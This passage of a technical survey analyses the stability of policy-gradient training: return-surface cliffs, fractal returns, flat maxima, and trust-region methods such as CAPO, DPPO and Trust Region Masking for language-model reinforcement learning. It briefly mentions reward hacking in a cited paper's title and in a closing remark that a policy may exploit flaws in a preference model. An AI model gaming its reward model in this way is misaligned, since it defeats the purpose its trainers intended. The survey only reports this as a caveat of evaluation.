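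*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) modifies CPO to limit the value at risk, the level that the cost of a run exceeds with no more than a chosen probability. Value at risk can also fail to reflect a sufficiently rare event. If the chosen probability is 1%, the second policy's value at risk is 0, because 99.9% of its runs cost nothing. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound on value at risk from the mean and variance of the cost. The second policy's variance is 999, so its bound is about 315, compared with 1 for the first policy. A learner that constrained this bound would therefore distinguish between the two policies, provided it had sampled enough runs to observe the disaster and estimate the variance.

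A safety filter, or shield, checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. It needs a reliable model of which states are unsafe and how actions lead to them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes such filters from methods that constrain expected cost, and notes that physical systems often still need safeguards during both training and deployment.

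## What return surfaces look like when measured

The earlier examples placed a cliff exactly where a gradient step would go over it. To find out whether trained policies sit near such cliffs, researchers change a policy's parameters slightly, run the new policy and record its return.

*Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) measured return surfaces for 27 tasks: five simple control problems such as CartPole, ten simulated mechanical systems and robots, and twelve Atari games. The team trained a PPO agent on each task using settings others had already tuned, and kept the best policy from training. They plotted undiscounted return because common software leaves the discount out of the state weights ρ_θ(s), and the resulting update is not the gradient of any function.

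### Surfaces around trained policies

For each policy, Sullivan and colleagues picked two random directions in parameter space and measured the return on a grid of points, usually 31 × 31, with at least 200,000 steps of experience per point. They scaled each direction so that its part for each unit had the same norm as that unit's weights. Without this scaling, a change of fixed size would disturb small weights far more than large ones.

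The easiest tasks had wide maxima, and CartPole's was a large plateau. The surfaces for Atari games that rarely give a reward were either flat or extremely noisy. In Montezuma's Revenge, the standard deviation of the return between episodes was more than five times the mean. The standard error of a plotted point averaged 65% of the mean, compared with 0.7% for CartPole, so some of the peaks in the Montezuma's Revenge plot could be noise. When Sullivan and colleagues retrained the agent 18 times on each of four tasks, the surfaces for a given task looked very similar. In three other tasks, deeper networks had maxima that were sharper, lower, or both.

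A smooth plot of return along random directions is weak evidence that training is safe. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the plot mostly shows places that training will not visit. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka et al., 2019) concludes that random two-dimensional slices often miss a problem that exists but rarely show one that doesn't.

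Hämäläinen and colleagues also studied a policy with a single parameter, θ, so they could plot it completely. The policy balances a pendulum by applying a torque equal to θ times the pendulum's angle. The best θ is about −0.1, but there is a worse local optimum near 0, where the pendulum hangs down and the agent saves effort. Local optima became more pronounced in longer episodes, because the pendulum had more time to move away from upright and accumulate cost.

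### Cliffs along the gradient

Sullivan and colleagues measured how return changes in the direction of training. For policies saved throughout training, they estimated the policy gradient from a million steps of experience, scaled it to length 1, and measured the return at distances up to 0.4 along it. Return often changed much faster along the gradient than in random directions. In almost every task, the return for some saved policies held steady or rose briefly and then dropped sharply. The most extreme drops were in easy tasks such as CartPole and the inverted double pendulum.

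In the inverted double pendulum, the return fell much faster along the gradient than in the opposite direction. A narrow symmetrical peak can look like a cliff if the scale of the plot is large enough, but it would not explain this difference because its return would fall equally fast in both directions.

In their later experiments, Sullivan and colleagues counted a policy as near a cliff if its return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04. To exclude drops caused by noise, they also required the fall to be at least a quarter of the range of returns across all the saved policies in the plot. If J has second derivatives, this criterion implies very large curvature. Suppose the return starts at a positive value J₀ with a slope of zero or more and falls by half within a distance t. By Taylor's theorem, the second derivative must be −J₀/t² or lower somewhere within that distance, which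 is −625J₀ or lower for t = 0.04.

The extreme curvature can occur away from the current policy, as in the constructed cliff example. *Cliff Diving* plots return but doesn't measure H, so it doesn't establish whether H at the current parameters could have been used to predict these drops. The distance of 0.04 also depends on the scale of the network's weights, and the scaling that Sullivan and colleagues used for random directions does not carry over to the gradient.

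### A2C and PPO near cliffs

A drop in a plotted return surface matters only if training updates cross it. Sullivan and colleagues tested this with 12 policies near cliffs and 12 others. They trained each policy for another 2,048 steps and compared its average return over 1,000 episodes before and after, repeating this ten times per policy. They used PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy gradient method that estimates advantages with a learned value function but has no clipping. The table shows the average change in return for each learning rate and number of steps per environment copy in each update.

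| Steps per update | Learning rate | A2C, cliff | A2C, elsewhere | PPO, cliff | PPO, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.000001 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.03% | +0.03% |
| 128 | 0.0001 | −4.0% | +2.3% | −0.01% | −0.03% |
| 128 | 0.01 | −0.3% | +2.0% | 0.0% | +0.4% |
| 128 | 0.5 | −8.5% | +1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,048 | 0.000001 | −0.5% | +0.2% | −0.1% | −0.4% |
| 2,048 | 0.0001 | −7.0% | +4.4% | −0.2% | −0.1% |
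| 2,048 | 0.01 | −3.9% | +2.9% | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| 2,048 | 0.5 | −3.6% | −0.3% | 0.0% | +0.3% |

With A2C, the return fell near cliffs in all eight settings and rose elsewhere in seven. This is good evidence that the cliffs are real and that ordinary policy gradient updates can go over them. But the drop in return does not grow steadily with the learning rate, so the results don't show that longer steps cause larger drops.

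The results for PPO are harder to interpret. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that PPO avoids cliffs, but its average return never changed by more than 0.4%, even though the learning rates differ by a factor of 500,000. An algorithm that left the policy almost unchanged would produce the same numbers. Changes this small are also close to the measurement error. In the plots for Ant, return varied between episodes by about 39% of its mean. At that level of variation, evaluation noise alone would give the average over 120 trials a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points.

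Sullivan and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. It doesn't isolate which part of PPO made the difference, and Engstrom and colleagues had already found that much of PPO's advantage came from code unrelated to clipping. Sullivan and colleagues also raised the learning rate and the number of steps so that updates would reach the cliffs. The experiment shows that cliffs can harm training, but not how often they do with well-tuned settings.

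### High-curvature directions of the loss

A later set of experiments suggests why cliffs appear along the gradient and not in random directions. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) tested PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also learns from old data, on twelve simulated control tasks with ten training runs each. It computed the 100 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues for the Hessian of the training loss, then measured what fraction of the gradient's squared length lay in the space they span.

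PPO's policy networks had about 5,000 parameters, so 100 random directions would contain about 2% of the gradient on average. For SAC's policy networks, which had about 70,000 parameters, they would contain 0.14%. The measured fractions were much larger for both algorithms, although they varied between tasks and stages of training. The high-curvature directions also changed slowly. Those found after 100,000 steps overlapped considerably with those found 400,000 steps later.

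Any surface with very unequal curvature should show some concentration of this kind. On a quadratic surface, the gradient is the Hessian multiplied by the displacement from the stationary point. If the eigenvalues along two directions are −100 and −1 and the parameters are equally far from the maximum along both, the gradient's component in the first direction is 100 times as large as in the second. The first direction therefore accounts for 99.99% of the gradient's squared length. As a result, the gradient tends to point in directions where a linear approximation of the return becomes inaccurate after the smallest step.

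*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* presents this result as a likely explanation of the cliffs, assuming that high curvature in the loss also appears in the return. The experiments did not test that assumption. The second derivatives of the loss also leave out the cross terms, which can be large in long tasks. Steep drops in return and high curvature in the loss both occur along the gradient, but neither study measured H in that direction.

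### The spread of returns after one update

The return surface around a policy can also be measured without derivatives. The learner computes many possible updates to a saved policy from different batches of data, applies each to a separate copy and measures the returns of the resulting policies. These returns form what *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) calls the post-update return distribution. Its lower tail indicates how often a single update produces a bad policy.

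*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro et al., 2023) found that popular algorithms for continuous control pass through "noisy neighborhoods", where one update can lead to a wide range of returns. Policies with similar returns can therefore differ in how likely the next update is to damage them. The paper also presents a procedure that moves a policy away from such regions to make it more robust.

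A wide distribution of returns after an update can come from noise on a steep but straight slope, without high curvature. If the update is αĝ and the gradient estimate ĝ has noise covariance Σ, the variance of the new return is about α²gᵀΣg, which does not contain H. Near a maximum, g is close to zero and this term vanishes. With normally distributed noise, the variance is then about ½α⁴tr((HΣ)²), which depends on curvature. Downward curvature also makes the distribution lopsided, because every deviation from the maximum reduces the return.

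Measuring the distribution of returns after an update takes a lot of computation during training because the learner must run many updated policies. Jabs and colleagues tried to narrow this distribution indirectly. They replaced PPO's value function with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and reduced the estimated advantage where the predicted distribution had heavy tails (high kurtosis). They trained agents ten times on each of four simulated robots. The table shows the standard deviation of return after an update. "Rejecting updates" is the method of Rahn and colleagues, which discards updates that worsen the lower tail of returns.

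| Task | PPO | Rejecting updates | Distributional value function | With kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75% on Walker2D and Hopper, but increased it by more than half on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps when the value function's predictions do not track the actual variation in returns. The correlation between the predictions and the actual variation was 0.74 on HalfCheetah and 0.5 or less on the other tasks, which fits their explanation. But there were only four tasks, and the evidence that the penalty is harmful when predictions are good comes from HalfCheetah alone. The standard deviation is also an imperfect measure of safety because it treats unusually good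 results like unusually bad ones.

### Flat maxima and robustness

If a small change in parameters can ruin a policy, a designer might prefer a flat maximum, where the return stays high over a wide region. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find such maxima by combining PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique from supervised learning. In terms of return, SAM looks for parameters whose worst return within a distance ρ is as high as possible. Each update has four steps:

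1. The learner computes the gradient g at the current parameters.
2. It moves a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the return fastest.
3. It computes the gradient at this worse point.
4. It returns to the original parameters and updates them with the second gradient.

To first order in ρ, the second gradient is g − ρHg/‖g‖. This is also the gradient of J − ρ‖g‖, so SAM favours regions where the return is less steep, without having to compute H.

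In the constructed cliff example, maximising the worst return within ρ = 0.1 moves the best θ from 0.725 to about 0.691. The expected return falls from 0.692 to 0.680, but the agent goes over the edge in 0.1% of runs instead of 0.3%. Lee and Yoon obtained a similar result in a navigation task with a narrow passage between two obstacles. The PPO agent took the shortest route, close to the obstacles, while the agent trained with SAM stayed farther from them. They also report that, on three simulated robots, flatter maxima made policies more robust to changes in actions, physics and rewards.

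Lee and Yoon's theory is weaker than their paper's title suggests. They call a maximum flat if every parameter change up to some length E leaves the return exactly the same, which requires H to be zero there. They then prove that the largest action change the policy tolerates is at most about E times the norm of the derivative of the average action with respect to θ. This upper limit does not guarantee any minimum robustness.

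*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contains a version of the proof with more explicit assumptions. Actions must have a normal distribution with fixed covariance, and for any small shift in the average action, some small parameter change must produce it. Even then, one parameter change shifts the actions in all states together. Disturbances on a real robot can push its actions in different directions in different states, and a flat maximum may not protect against that combination.

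Flatness in parameter space depends on how the network represents the policy, for the same reasons that the eigenvalues of H do. *SHAPO* (2026), which adapts SAM to safe exploration, notes that researchers in supervised learning have defined neighbourhoods by how similar the networks' functions are instead of by the distance between their parameters. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) extends the search for flat maxima to language models.

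### When return has no derivative

All these methods assume that the return changes smoothly at some scale. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) shows that in some control tasks J has no gradient, and therefore no Hessian, at certain parameters.

Suppose the environment and policy are deterministic, and two runs start from slightly different states. In many physical systems, the gap between the runs grows roughly like e^(λt), where λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the fastest rate at which nearby runs separate. Discounting multiplies the effect at time t by γᵗ, so the discounted gap changes by a factor of γe^λ per step. If this factor is below 1, the total effect is proportional to the original gap. If it is above 1, the discounted gap grows until the runs are as far apart as the task allows.

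Changing the policy parameters also separates the runs. When λ is greater than −ln γ, Wang and colleagues prove that

|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ C‖θ′ − θ‖ᵖ, where p = −ln γ/λ

for some constant C and any θ′ close enough to θ. Since p is less than 1, the bound shrinks more slowly than the parameter change. The average slope between θ and θ′ can therefore grow without limit as they get closer, in which case J has no derivative at θ.

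The simplest example from Wang and colleagues has a state s between −1 and 1. The policy chooses the action a = θs, and the next state is a, clipped to the same range. The cost at each step is |s|, so the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 when γ = 0.99. When θ = 1.2, an agent that starts at 0 stays there and incurs no cost. If it starts at one millionth, the state grows by 20% per step and reaches 1 after 76 steps, and the cost is 1 at every step from then on. The total discounted cost is about 49, and their simpler lower bound gives 46.

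Making the initial shift a million times smaller only reduces the cost to about 23. Since p is 0.055, halving the shift lowers the bound by just 4%. But with γ = 0.8, γe^λ is 0.96, so a shift of one millionth adds at most 0.000025 to the cost.

This example changes the starting state, but changing a parameter can have the same effect. If the policy is a = 1.2s + b and the agent starts at 0, increasing b from 0 to one millionth raises the cost from 0 to about 54.

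The theorem only limits how fast J can change, so by itself it does not prove that J is rough. Wang and colleagues point out that a constant cost gives a smooth J whatever the dynamics. For J to be rough, the cost has to differ between the runs after they separate.

### Measured roughness

Wang and colleagues tested for roughness without a formula by sampling parameters from a normal distribution around a policy and calculating how much J varied. If J changes at most in proportion to the parameters, its variance should shrink at least as fast as the square of the distribution's standard deviation. A logarithmic plot of variance against standard deviation should then have a slope of about 2 or more. A lower slope suggests that J has no derivative at that policy.

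For an inverted pendulum, the slope was 1.98, which is consistent with a smooth return. The slope was 0.86 for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, corresponding to an estimated exponent p of about 0.43. Hopper, a one-legged robot, also had a slope far below 2. These estimates used γ = 0.9. When Wang and colleagues plotted J along an estimated gradient, the acrobot and Hopper curves became rougher as γ rose and looked completely irregular at γ = 0.99. The points on the acrobot plot were spaced in steps of only 10⁻⁷ along that gradient.

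These tests used untrained policies with random parameters, so the results do not show that trained policies end up in equally rough regions. Wang and colleagues also removed the policy's randomness before measuring J, and that randomness can make J smooth.

### Conditions that restore smoothness

The theorem depends on an infinite run, in which even a tiny difference has time to grow. Wang and colleagues note that J is smooth if the run is finite and the dynamics are differentiable, assuming the cost and policy are too. Their plots used the first 1,000 steps of each run, so for a task with differentiable dynamics the curves would look smooth at a fine enough scale.

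A return surface may be smooth only at a scale too small to help the learner. In the one-dimensional example, a shift in the starting state is about 870,000 times as large after 75 steps. The cost of a run that long has a finite gradient, but the gradient predicts the cost accurately only for extremely small changes. In such a task, H may exist, but the smoothness constant L may be so large that a step of 1/L makes almost no progress.

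J is also smooth when the task has finitely many states and the action probabilities are smooth functions of θ. The values then solve a finite set of linear equations whose coefficients vary smoothly with θ, and discounting guarantees a unique solution. Some tasks with continuous states have similar guarantees. For example, Wang and colleagues cite a result that the objective for controlling a linear system with a quadratic cost is almost smooth wherever the cost is finite.

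The most general remedy is to randomize the actions. The likelihood-ratio formula for H contains no derivatives of the environment, so H exists even when the dynamics are chaotic or the reward jumps, as long as rewards are bounded and the action distribution meets the conditions of Papini and colleagues.

In the example with b, adding noise to the actions makes J smooth in b, but it also makes both policies worse. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the state soon drifts away from 0 whether b is zero or one millionth, and the expected cost is about 80 in both cases. Without noise, the cost was 0 for b = 0 and 54 for b = 10⁻⁶.

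The smoothing also disappears as the noise approaches zero. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a single parameter sets both a shift in the action and the width of the noise. As that parameter goes to zero, the return has the same exponent p as in the deterministic case. They argue that this limit matters because good policies in most control tasks are deterministic, so training tends to reduce the noise. An engineer who trains with noise but deploys the average action should also measure the deployed policy's return directly, because the smooth J describes the noisy policy.

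### Reward jumps and lost learning signals

Even when noise makes J smooth, a jump in the reward can leave the learner without useful data. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studies this in a repeated first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A competitor always bids 5, so the agent's best bids are just above 5, where it wins at the lowest price. These bids are right next to the jump in the reward, because any bid below 5 wins nothing.

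If an update pushes the bids below 5, the agent may lose every auction in the next batch. All its returns are then zero, and so is the REINFORCE gradient estimate. For example, if bids average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent wins about once in 30,000 auctions, and about 99% of batches of 250 bids contain no win. The slope and curvature of J are also close to zero there, so a method that selected only for flatness would favour this region.

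Kumar and colleagues trained agents whose bids initially averaged 10, so they won from the start. They ran each configuration three times, with 250 bids per update. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, all three REINFORCE agents improved briefly and then fell to almost zero reward. An actor-critic method, which uses a learned value function to judge each action, learned for longer at 10⁻⁸, but all three runs eventually collapsed and stayed near zero until training ended. At 10⁻⁹, no run collapsed within 500 updates, but learning was so slow that the policies may not have reached the dangerous region.

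Limiting the length of each parameter update largely solved the problem for REINFORCE. The limit works by dividing the gradient by approximately its length, so no update moves the parameters further than a chosen distance. All REINFORCE runs then reached and kept high rewards. Changing the network's output function from ReLU to a smooth alternative also helped at some learning rates.

With both changes, all three actor-critic runs at the largest update length tested still collapsed, earning substantial rewards before falling to nearly zero. To find out why, Kumar and colleagues examined one of the earlier fixed-rate runs shortly before it collapsed. In a state with two auctions left, a bid just above 5 had a true value of about 15, and a losing bid had a true value of about 10. But the learned value function implied values of about −5 and 0, which pushed the agent to bid below the threshold.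 Shorter steps reduce how far such an error moves the policy in one update, but they do not correct its direction.

Kumar and colleagues did not test TRPO or PPO, but a KL limit might help. As in the constructed cliff example, a limit of 0.01 would let each update move the average bid by at most 0.14 standard deviations if the standard deviation stays fixed. Moving from two standard deviations above the threshold to two below would take almost 30 updates, and many of those batches would contain both wins and losses. That would give REINFORCE time to change direction, but an agent with a badly wrong value function could keep moving the same way.

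## Curvature and trust regions in language-model training

A language model is also a policy, and engineers who train it by reinforcement learning face the same choice of step length. The difference is scale, since a run can contain thousands of decisions and the network can have billions of parameters.

### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. Current models have more than 100,000 possible actions in each state. For a mathematics problem, the reward usually comes only at the end and is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, J is then the probability of a correct answer.

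GRPO, the baseline in most of the experiments below, generates a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, every token in those two gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the other six gets −0.58. A wrong answer may contain hundreds of sensible tokens, and GRPO discourages all of them equally.

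An answer of 4,096 tokens contains about 8.4 million pairs of choices that can contribute to the cross terms of H.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H and F each have 49 billion billion entries, which would take up about 200 million terabytes at four bytes each. Hessian-vector products avoid storing either matrix, but using them to check the effect of each token separately takes a lot of computation, because a batch of 96 answers with up to 1,024 tokens each can contain almost 100,000 tokens.

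### Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization

Melo and colleagues propose Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), which makes these checks practical to compute by modelling only the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn the text into a list of features h. The last layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W to give each token in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If h stays fixed, this is a softmax policy with linear scores, so its derivatives have simple formulas.

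Each update has five stages:

1. The model generates answers, and the learner assigns an advantage to each token.
2. For each token, CAPO calculates how the optimiser would change W if it learned from that token alone.
3. From this change Δ, it predicts a shift in return, m_H = gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ, and a shift in policy, m_F = ½ΔᵀFΔ, using last-layer estimates of g, H and F.
4. It rejects the token if either prediction is outside a set limit.
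5. The optimiser updates the whole model with the accepted tokens.

CAPO never builds the matrices, because both predictions reduce to products of short vectors. For a single token with advantage A, the formulas simplify to

m_F = ½x²

m_H = A(x + ½x² − ½s²)

Here x is the first-order change in the log-probability of the chosen token, and s² is the variance of the score changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. The expression in brackets is the second-order approximation of π_new/π_old − 1, so m_H is the token's contribution to the gain in the surrogate objective.

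In the main experiments, CAPO limited m_F to 0.0001 and required m_H to lie between −0.01 and 0.01. By the formulas above, these limits reject any token whose own step would change its probability by more than about 1.4%, or about 1% if the advantage is 1.

At this size, the second derivatives often make little difference. If the model chooses between two tokens and picks the one with probability 0.1, the curvature terms add only 0.00004 to m_H when x = 0.01 and A = 1. They matter more when the model is almost certain. For a token with probability 0.99, they cancel about half of the first-order term.

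The test also measures only how a token's step affects that same token. Because all tokens share W, a step that barely changes one token's choice could have a larger effect on others. Melo and colleagues checked for this by calculating the shifts for whole batches, and found that they stayed small and smooth under CAPO.

### What CAPO's Hessian leaves out

The H in CAPO is A₁ + A₂ without the cross terms, because Melo and colleagues hold the state weights and advantages fixed when they differentiate the policy gradient formula. With fixed features, A₂ is zero, so only A₁ remains. The last-layer model also leaves out the curvature of all earlier layers and their interactions with W.

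Omitting the cross terms can reverse the sign of the curvature. Suppose an answer is correct only if the model gets ten critical tokens right, each with probability 0.9, and a single log-odds parameter controls all ten. The expected return is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The sum A₁ + A₂ is −0.28, but the cross terms add 0.31, so H is about +0.03. CAPO's formula would predict that the return curves sharply downward when it curves slightly upward.

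The error makes the learner too cautious in this case. In the room task described earlier, leaving out the cross terms has the opposite effect and makes the return look better than it is.

### The CAPO experiments

Melo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset of competition problems. They compared a standard setting, with a learning rate of 0.000003 and 1,152 answers per update, with an aggressive setting that used five times the learning rate and one-twelfth the batch size. The aggressive setting is riskier because the steps are longer and the gradient, estimated from fewer answers, is noisier.

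GRPO, a variant called Dr. GRPO, and REINFORCE all collapsed in the aggressive setting. Their accuracy fell well below its starting level and did not recover. CAPO stayed stable. Compared with GRPO in the standard setting, it needed 30 times fewer generated answers on MATH and 9 times fewer on a suite of eight benchmarks. It rejected at most about 8% of tokens early in training and less than 2% later. Its calculations took less than 3% of training time.

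Most of the saving comes from CAPO's batch, which is twelve times smaller and so accounts for a factor of 12. The remaining factor of about 2.5 on MATH comes from reaching the same accuracy in fewer updates. On the benchmark suite, CAPO needed about a third more updates than standard GRPO. The baselines also learned quickly before they collapsed, so an engineer who saved the model regularly could have kept some of the same benefit.

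Adding the token filter to Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE also prevented their collapse. This is good evidence that rejecting a few tokens can stabilise training, but each method needed different limits, which the team chose by hand. These ranged from 0.0005 to 0.1 for m_H and from 0.00001 to 0.001 for m_F. For both variants, the filter failed when CAPO modelled a plain gradient step instead of the Adam optimiser that trained the model.

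The predicted policy shift, m_F, was the clearer warning sign of instability. Over whole batches, it was much higher for the methods that collapsed than for CAPO and standard GRPO. Sharp peaks in m_H also coincided with instability, but the size of m_H depends on how each method scales the advantages, so a high value does not necessarily indicate instability. The experiments do not test the two limits separately, so it remains unclear whether predicting the return adds any benefit beyond limiting the change in policy.

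Two common safeguards, clipping and a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, did worse. To test clipping, Melo and colleagues trained on each batch two or five times, because clipping has no effect on a single step from the current policy. A clipping range of 0.2 did not prevent collapse, and narrower ranges improved stability but lowered accuracy. The KL penalty had the same trade-off, since it helped only when it was strong. Its gradient can also become extremely large if the original model gave a token almost no probability.

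### Bounds that fail for long answers

Trust-region theory promises more than good average results, but its bounds grow quickly with the length of an answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work out the classical bound for answers of T tokens and rewards between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies for any next token. The surrogate's error is then at most

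T(T − 1)δ

With T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001, the bound is 1,677. The return cannot change by more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Even for 100 tokens, it is 0.99. Reducing it to 0.1 for the 4,096-token answer would require a δ of about 6 × 10⁻⁹.

Part of this growth with the square of the length is real, because the cross terms link pairs of tokens. But the classical bound overstates the growth because it adds up small probabilities without capping the sum at 1. By the last token, its upper bound on the probability that the two policies have produced different texts is 29.

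Li and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by summing KL divergences along the answer instead. For T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001, the values used in the table, the sum before the last token is at most 0.41, which limits the total variation distance between the two distributions of text to 0.45. The KL divergence over the entire answer, if known, can tighten the bound further.

| Information in the bound | Growth with length | Largest error |
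|---|---|---|
| Per-token KL, classical method | T² | 1,677 |
| Per-token KL, tighter method | T^1.5 | 35 |
| Per-token KL and an answer-level KL of 0.01 | T | 8.2 |
| Total variation of 0.005 per token and 0.05 per answer | T | 4.1 |

The best result is about 400 times smaller than the classical one but still more than four times the maximum reward. At these values the guarantee could not certify an improvement, although Li and colleagues describe it as non-vacuous.

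*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a different bound. When rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, the surrogate's error is at most 4D, where D is the expected sum of the total variation distances over an answer's tokens. This avoids the factor T², but the surrogate can never predict a gain of more than 2D, so subtracting 4D never leaves a positive number. The bound therefore limits how far the return can fall but cannot show that it will rise.

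The theorem for CAPO has a similar weakness. Its discounted version guarantees that the return rises if the predicted gain is at least C√δ_F, where δ_F limits the policy shift. With γ = 0.99 and advantages no larger than 1, C is about 28,000. For δ_F = 0.0001, the predicted gain must be at least 280, but a policy shift that small limits it to about 1.4, so no update qualifies. Lowering δ_F does not help, because the required gain and the largest possible gain both shrink in proportion to its square root.

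As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem also assumes that the learner knows the true shifts in return and policy, whereas CAPO estimates them from the last layer. The theorem requires each accepted step to have a predicted gain above a positive threshold, but the experiments used a symmetric range, which admits tokens with a slightly negative predicted gain and rejects those with a strongly positive one. The theorem therefore does not explain the stability CAPO showed in experiments.

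### Masking whole answers

Language-model training has a further source of error because the policy that generates the answers is not exactly the one being trained on them. Engineers generate text with fast inference software and compute gradients with separate training software. These programs round numbers differently, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities. The difference can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, because a rounding error can change which parts process the token.

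Suppose the inference software gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, so the ratio is 900. If the answer was wrong, PPO's clipped objective keeps the full gradient because the token appears to have become far too likely. The resulting update is very large, even though a numerical error produced the ratio.

In such cases, Trust Region Masking excludes the entire answer from the gradient. The training software has the probabilities from both programs, so it can calculate the exact KL divergence at every token and check whether any value exceeds δ. Li and colleagues argue that removing only the token that exceeds δ is not enough, because the two policies still differ as much as before.

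Removing the answer does not change the policies either. The theorem applies only if the KL limit holds in every context the model could reach, including those it did not sample. If the mask removes even one answer, that condition is false. Li and colleagues accept this and describe the mask as a diagnostic and a way to keep damaging data out of the gradient. They recommend keeping the acceptance rate above 70%, a practical guide that does not satisfy the theorem.

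The mask also removes long answers more often. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, the mask removes about 1% of 100-token answers and 34% of 4,096-token answers. This could discourage long reasoning, so the paper develops variants that correct for length.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME25, a set of 2025 competition questions. PPO clipping made training less stable and lowered the score. Masking kept training stable with a limit of 0.05 on the largest KL divergence in an answer, or 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 failed when used separately but worked together, which suggests that both isolated spikes and small accumulated differences can harm training.

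A per-token limit of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the table. At that limit, the tighter method that uses only the per-token KL gives a bound of about 2,600 for 4,096 tokens. The experiments support masking as a practical filter, but they ran far outside the range where that bound is informative.

### Replacing the ratio in PPO

PPO's probability ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed when the vocabulary is large. Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tokens:

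| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

With a clipping range of 0.2, PPO restricts the change to the rare token but permits the change to the common one, even though that change moves 19 times as much probability.

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) keeps PPO's structure but replaces the test on the probability ratio with a limit on the total variation distance or KL divergence. It blocks a token's gradient only if the policy has gone past the limit and the update would push it further away. To save memory, the simplest version treats the vocabulary as two options, the chosen token and everything else. The total variation distance is then the absolute change in the chosen token's probability. This can miss changes among the other tokens, but a version that tracked the 20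 most likely tokens performed about the same.

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. Methods without a trust region collapsed even at very low learning rates, while DPPO, which has one, came close to a perfect score. DPPO also collapsed, however, when its trust region measured change from probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of the original probabilities from the inference software.

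In a further experiment to identify the harmful updates, Qi and colleagues took an unstable method and blocked only updates that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more after a wrong answer. This stabilised training, although these were at most 0.5% of all updates. Blocking only decreases of 0.8 or more was not enough. The researchers suggest that strongly penalising high-probability tokens damages what the model has learned, but the experiment shows only that blocking these updates prevents collapse.

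The result fits CAPO's finding that rejecting a small share of tokens is enough, but the two methods would reject different tokens. CAPO's m_F depends on the relative change in a token's probability, as PPO's ratio does. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.00102 exceeds CAPO's limit, but DPPO would ignore it. In a separate experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned faster when Qi and colleagues removed the clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. CAPO may therefore discard some useful tokens.

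DPPO also did better than GRPO in larger tests on competition mathematics, including tests with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. It learned faster and remained stable in all five configurations, while the baselines often became unstable or collapsed.

Instead of blocking gradients, *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) changes the policy's output by projecting each new token distribution onto the nearest one within a KL limit of the old one. If the old probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), the proposed ones are (0.9, 0.1) and the limit is 0.02, the result is about (0.6, 0.4). The projection is differentiable, so tokens beyond the limit can still contribute to learning. To reduce computation, it uses only the most important tokens in the vocabulary. Becker and colleagues report faster and more stable training than with clipping, and higher final success rates.

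These replacements for clipping all limit the change in behaviour without estimating H. The evidence for them is at least as broad as the evidence for CAPO's curvature estimates.

### Stability and harmful behaviour

These experiments mostly measure accuracy on mathematics problems and whether training collapses. An engineer can discard a collapsed model before anyone uses it, so the results are weak evidence about settings where a policy can do harm during training.

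Qi and colleagues ran the test closest to ordinary assistant behaviour, training two models on human preference data. A separate model trained to predict those preferences gave DPPO higher scores than GRPO. One of the trained models also did well on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of answers. Neither evaluation measures the rate of harmful answers, and a higher score from the preference model can also mean that the policy exploits flaws in that model.

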